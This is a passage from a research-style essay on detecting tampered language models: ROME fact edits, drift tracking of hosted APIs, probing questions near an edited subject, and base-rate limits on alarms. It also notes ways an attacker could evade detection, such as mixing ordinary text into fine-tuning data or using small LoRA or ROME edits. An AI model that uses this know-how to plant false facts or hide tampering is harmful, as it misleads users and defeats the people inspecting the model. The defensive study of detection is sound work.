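The method also mostly fails if the person doing the fine-tuning interleaves ordinary text with the training documents. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text as training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. The added text also made the false facts harder to teach in Llama 3.2 1B, but this effect was smaller in the other two models. An attacker could therefore hide from this method by accepting a moderate loss in how well the model learns the false facts. Chat training on many topics left little or no trace even without added text.

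### Would this work on a ROME edit?

None of the 33 models contained a rank-one edit, and nobody seems to have published such a test. But the interference coefficient predicts part of the result. Because it is linear in the second key, the average change that a ROME edit makes to the edited layer's output over many tokens is

p(k_e, k̄) δ

where k̄ is the average of their keys. This average change points along δ, or directly away from it, so it could in principle reveal the new object.

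The change should be small, because the average of p over ordinary text can't be larger than its typical size. For a typical edit to GPT-2 XL, the average shift is therefore at most about 1% of the shift at the edited subject. The inspector might still be able to read a shift this small, by running both models on identical text and scaling up the difference. But the layers between the edited one and the middle of the model might distort the shift, and the first five tokens of a text may not be typical of the rest.

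Even if the method worked, the inspector would learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the weights, since every column of the difference between the original and edited matrices is a multiple of δ. The Activation Difference Lens might then help translate δ into words.

### Drift in a hosted model's answers

Someone who uses a model through a company's servers has neither its weights nor its hidden states, but can keep a record of its earlier answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then calculate the average change between two periods:

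S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of tokens. The log-probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, because servers process each request together with others. To see how large S can become by chance, Chauvin and colleagues pool the two sets of records and repeatedly split them at random.

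They tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. S was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a similar measure based on 100 algebra questions. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking once an hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

Since the letter "x" has nothing to do with the change, this also counts as detection by spillover. But the altered versions came from fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise, and most of these changes affected weights throughout the model. The hardest to detect came from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds low-rank updates, here to the attention layers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than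 a step of ordinary fine-tuning. A ROME edit has an even lower rank but can be large, so these results don't show whether the method would detect one.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its output tokens. The researchers look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, and request answers at a temperature near zero. The model divides its logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates small differences. If a change to the model moves the gap between two tied logits from 0 to 0.01, the probability of the leading token rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001.

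They prove that, for tied prompts, sensitivity to almost every direction of weight change grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. A localized edit could be an exception, because it can't break the tie at any temperature if the edited subject's key has no overlap with any key in the prompt. Real overlaps are rarely zero, but ROME keeps them small on average, and ordinary variation between requests could hide the effect. Both papers tested their methods on the same kinds of altered model and on live services, but not on edits to single facts.

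### Asking questions near the edit

General exams are a poor way to look for spillover. After Mao and colleagues used ROME to put false facts into Llama 3 8B, its score fell only from 62.2% to 61.1% on the BoolQ reading test and from 33.0% to 31.9% on a general-knowledge test. Yet in the same study, ROME left only 42% of the answers to the locality questions, which the edits should not affect, unchanged. The exams contained too few of the affected questions to show the damage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with tests of tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, where a single overall score would have missed a change concentrated in a few areas.

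Spillover is much stronger for other questions about the edited subject. An edited model often answers them with the new object, as in the over-ripple results above. An inspector who suspects that someone has altered some fact about the Eiffel Tower could ask who built it, how tall it is and what it is made of. If "Rome" keeps appearing among the answers, that is a more specific warning sign than ordinary mistakes, because an edit pushes all the values it affects along the same vector, δ. CLARE could suggest other subjects to check.

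This would be a true test for spillover and wouldn't need a reference model. But nobody seems to have measured how many edits it would catch, or how often unedited models repeat an answer in this way. The test also requires the inspector to guess the subject or a close neighbour, because the new object rarely appears in answers about other subjects. Wrong answers alone are weak evidence of an edit, since unedited models make many mistakes too.

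### What an alarm is worth

A detector can do well in these experiments and still be wrong most of the time in practice, because the tests contain far more edits than an inspector is likely to meet. Suppose a detector finds 95% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones, and that one model in 1,000 has been altered. For 100,000 models, the expected numbers are:

| | Altered | Unaltered |
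|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 1.9%. In general, if b is the share of models that are altered, s the share of these that the detector finds, and f the share of unaltered models that it wrongly flags, the share of correct alarms is

s b / (s b + f (1 − b))

The inspector would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms in this example to be correct. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct alarms to 27%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two tests that both react to ordinary fine-tuning would often be wrong about the same models.

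The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common malicious edits are. An inspector can also focus on suspicious models, such as those uploaded by unknown accounts under names that imitate a well-known developer's. If one in ten of those models is altered, 68% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

The same calculation applies to individual facts. On GPT-J and zsRE, the DEED classifier's precision and recall for ROME imply that it wrongly flags about 1.4% of unedited facts. If one fact in 1,000 is edited, only 6.6% of its flags would be correct. For MEMIT on CounterFact, it wrongly flags about 20% of unedited facts, and 0.4% of its flags would be correct at the same rate of editing. Checking 1,000 facts in an unedited model with the ROME detector would produce about 14 flags. A single flag is therefore very weak evidence of an edit, though it can help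 an inspector decide which answers to check first.

### Honest updates

Many alarms correctly detect a change but don't show whether it was tampering. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 versions of models on commercial services every hour, for more than four months in all, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Companies make many ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning a model further, storing its weights with less precision to save money, or moving it to different processors. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

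This makes drift a poor sign of tampering, even if the detector is perfect. Suppose each service changes 0.86 times a year for ordinary reasons, and someone maliciously edits one service in 1,000 each year. If a detector flagged every change and nothing else, about 0.1% of its alarms would be for malicious edits.

Asking about a particular fact reduces this problem, because moving a model to different processors shouldn't make it overconfident about the Eiffel Tower. Honest corrections are still hard to distinguish from tampering. If a developer uses ROME to replace Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as Germany's chancellor, the new answer should show the same overconfidence as a lie inserted by ROME. Li and colleagues found factual updates the easiest of their six categories to recognise, but the harmful edits in their data were mostly offensive, biased or dangerous statements. An inoffensive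 falsehood, such as a wrong location for the Eiffel Tower, would look like a factual update. To tell the two apart, an inspector has to check whether the new answer is true, or whether the developer announced the change.
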